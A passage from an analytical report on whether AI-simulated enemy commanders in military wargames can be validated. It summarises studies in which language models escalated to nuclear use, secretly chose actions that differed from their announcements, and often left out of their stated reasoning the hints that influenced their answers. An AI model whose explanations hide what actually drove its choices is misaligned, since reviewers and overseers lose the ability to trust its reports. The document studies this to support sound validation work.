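The researchers then described every member of a team as a strict pacifist, or every member as an "aggressive sociopath". Neither description made a statistically significant difference to any model's choices. This was in effect a response test, and all three models failed it. A reviewer who approved the descriptions would have approved text that had no measurable influence on the simulation.

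Other parts of the instructions had unexpected effects. GPT-3.5 became more likely to fire on Chinese vessels when the instructions included the president's priorities, which were to protect American service members, limit damage to the carrier group and avoid escalation, in that order. Models also made more aggressive choices when asked to write out the team's discussion instead of stating the decision directly, although the simulated players hardly ever disagreed with each other. A designer who adds a discussion only to make the output more readable might unintentionally change the commander's decisions.

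The three models are old, and Lamparth and colleagues expected better models to produce better discussions. The players also represented Americans, so the study doesn't show how well a model imitates a foreign leader. Researchers have no comparable group of human players to recruit to test that.

### Twenty-one nuclear crises

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) tested newer models as rival leaders. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games, six between each pair of models and one by each model against itself. Written profiles described one leader, President Alpha, as cautious, intellectual and concerned about image, and the other, Premier Beta, as unpredictable, dramatic and willing to take risks.

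In each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. They chose from 30 actions described in words, which Payne scored from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for strategic nuclear war.

In 95 percent of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons. No model ever chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. The models also differed greatly from each other under the same written conditions, as in three games of a scenario about defending an alliance:

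| Players | Highest level reached | Turns |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash | 850 (threat of a strategic nuclear strike) | 16 |
| GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 | 575 (tactical nuclear use) | 19 |
| GPT-5.2 and itself | 125 (nuclear signaling) | 40 |

Payne reports that each model kept its distinctive style whichever leader it played. The profiles did affect the wording; a Claude model playing Premier Beta, for example, wrote about exploiting its "unpredictable reputation". But GPT-5.2 never described unpredictability as a strategy, while Gemini did so in 29 percent of its turns. So the choice of vendor appears to be a larger assumption about the enemy than the profile a reviewer would read.

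Time limits also seemed to matter. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games without a deadline and won six of its eight games with one. The median of its highest levels rose from 175 to 900. A reviewer who saw only the open-ended games would have called it restrained. However, the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so we can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario, and 21 games are too few for precise estimates.

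Some of the aggression may come from the written rules of the game. After each turn, the side that had chosen the higher level gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a large enough lead won the game. A side that concedes therefore loses territory unless the other side concedes at least as much. The models saw the results of every earlier turn and could have noticed the pattern. Payne finds the absence of concessions "remarkable, puzzling, and somewhat alarming", but this rule may partly explain it. Another rule sometimes replaced a chosen action with a more extreme one, to represent accidents. This second rule accounts for two of the three times a model reached strategic nuclear war. Both rules are written down, so reviewers can find them, and a program could run the games again without them.

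GPT-5.2's restraint is harder to explain. Payne suspects it comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training favors the ones they like. Raters who prefer diplomatic language could have made the model reluctant to escalate. If so, a simulated enemy's caution would come from a vendor's idea of a helpful assistant. But Payne notes that nobody outside OpenAI can prove this without details of the training.

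### What vendors disclose

Those details are scarce. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores developers of large AI models on how much they disclose. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and training data was among the subjects on which companies disclosed least. Changes to the index may explain part of the fall. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that the new edition raised the standard for several of its 100 indicators and scored four of the 13 companies for the first time.

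Vendors differ widely in how much they disclose about their models. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) reports that the best companies scored around 75 on transparency and the middle group around 35. A defense program could make disclosure a criterion for choosing a model, though even a high score doesn't guarantee a full account of the training data.

The European Union's AI Act requires somewhat more. Developers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of their training content, using a template that the European Commission issued in July 2025. The template covers the main kinds of source, such as public datasets, licensed data, user data and synthetic data, and includes a list of the most heavily used web domains. Developers of models already on the market in early August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

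Such a summary would be of limited use for reviewing a simulated commander. Payne suggests that the models may treat tactical nuclear weapons as usable because their training text includes Cold War strategy literature that does the same. A list of web domains might show that this literature was probably included, but not how much of it there was or whether it influenced the choices. Even a complete copy of the text would be far too long for any review team to read, and later training on human ratings would have changed the model again.

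### Stated reasons as a conceptual model

A language model, however, can generate written reasons for its choices. In Payne's games, the three models generated about 780,000 words of reasoning on credibility, the opponent's intentions and the risk of escalation. An expert could review this text much like a conceptual model if it describes what determined the choices.

Payne sees evidence both for and against the idea that the models' written reasoning guided their choices. Each model had to write its assessment and forecast before it chose an action, so it couldn't invent them afterwards to fit the choice. Claude described a limit just below all-out nuclear war and never crossed it. But in the open-ended games, GPT-5.2 repeatedly wrote that its position was getting worse and then chose restraint anyway. The order of writing is also weak evidence, because a model can write a sensible assessment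 first and still choose for some other reason.

Researchers have measured this more directly by giving a model a question with a hint toward a particular answer, such as a remark that a professor favors option B. If the hint changes the model's answer, the model's explanation should mention it. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 percent of such cases, and DeepSeek's R1 in 39 percent.

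*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a hint had influenced an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download). These models write a long "thinking" text before their final answer, and the study checked both for references to the hint.

| Thinking text | Final answer | Share of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions the hint | Mentions the hint | 32.4% |
| Mentions the hint | Omits it | 55.4% |
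| Omits it | Mentions the hint | 0.5% |
| Omits it | Omits it | 11.8% |

A reviewer who read only the final answers would miss the hint in about two thirds of the cases. Reading the thinking text as well would lower that to about 12 percent. That figure is much better than those from 2025, but the models were different, and this study counted keywords, which can show that a hint was mentioned but not that it was acknowledged as the reason for the answer.

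The assessments and rationales in Payne's games were part of the models' requested output, so the less favorable rate for final answers may be more relevant. Some vendors provide only a summary of the thinking text, so a program that wants the full text should confirm that it is available before choosing a vendor. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports that omissions vary considerably between model families, and that models acknowledge hints involving social pressure less often than hints involving broken rules. If this carries over to wargames, a simulated commander might be least likely to mention the influence of an adviser, such as the AI advisers in GenWar's exercises.

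A hint is also the easiest kind of influence to report, because it appears in the instructions. If the model learned a preference for restraint from human ratings during training, nothing in the instructions corresponds to it, and the model may be unable to report it.

A simulated commander's stated reasons are therefore better used as hypotheses to test than as a conceptual model. Suppose the commander writes that it attacked because its alliance was about to collapse. The program can run the game 100 times with a weak alliance and 100 times with a strong one. If the commander attacks in 70 games of the first group and 68 of the second, the alliance probably wasn't the reason. This is an advantage of simulated commanders, since human players could never repeat a crisis that often.

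### What the Defense Intelligence Agency could review

The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) is the final validation authority for simulated foreign forces and for simulated US national and joint intelligence processes. In an exercise like GenWar's, one language model might play the enemy leader, an American intelligence adviser and a Navy commander. DIA would be responsible for validating the first two roles and the Navy for validating the third, although all three would run on the same weights.

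For an air-combat agent, DIA analysts could compare the simulated aircraft, weapons and sensors with the real enemy's, and ask whether enemy pilots would share the priorities in the reward. They would object at once to Lockheed Martin's agent because it flies an F-16 and has perfect information. They would still have to watch the agent fly to find out what it learned from the reward.

For a simulated commander, DIA could review the profile, the list of available actions and the forces on each side. It could then ask for tests that compare the simulated commander's responses with its analysts' predictions of how the real leader would react if, say, an ally withdrew or a deadline approached.

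Those predictions need to be based on a referent, which the Department of Defense defines as a "codified body of knowledge" about the thing being simulated. Here, the referent might be DIA's written assessment of the leader. The program would naturally want to include that assessment in the model's instructions. But if DIA then judged the games by the same assessment, agreement would show only that the model had followed its instructions. The rule against validating a simulation with the data used to create it is meant to prevent this circularity.

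Past crises may not provide an independent test of a commercial model, even though analysts know what the leader decided. The model was probably trained on news reports and histories of those crises, and nobody can rule this out without a full account of its training data. It might therefore reproduce a decision from memory. Classified records of decisions that never became public would make a better test, as long as the program kept them out of the model's instructions.
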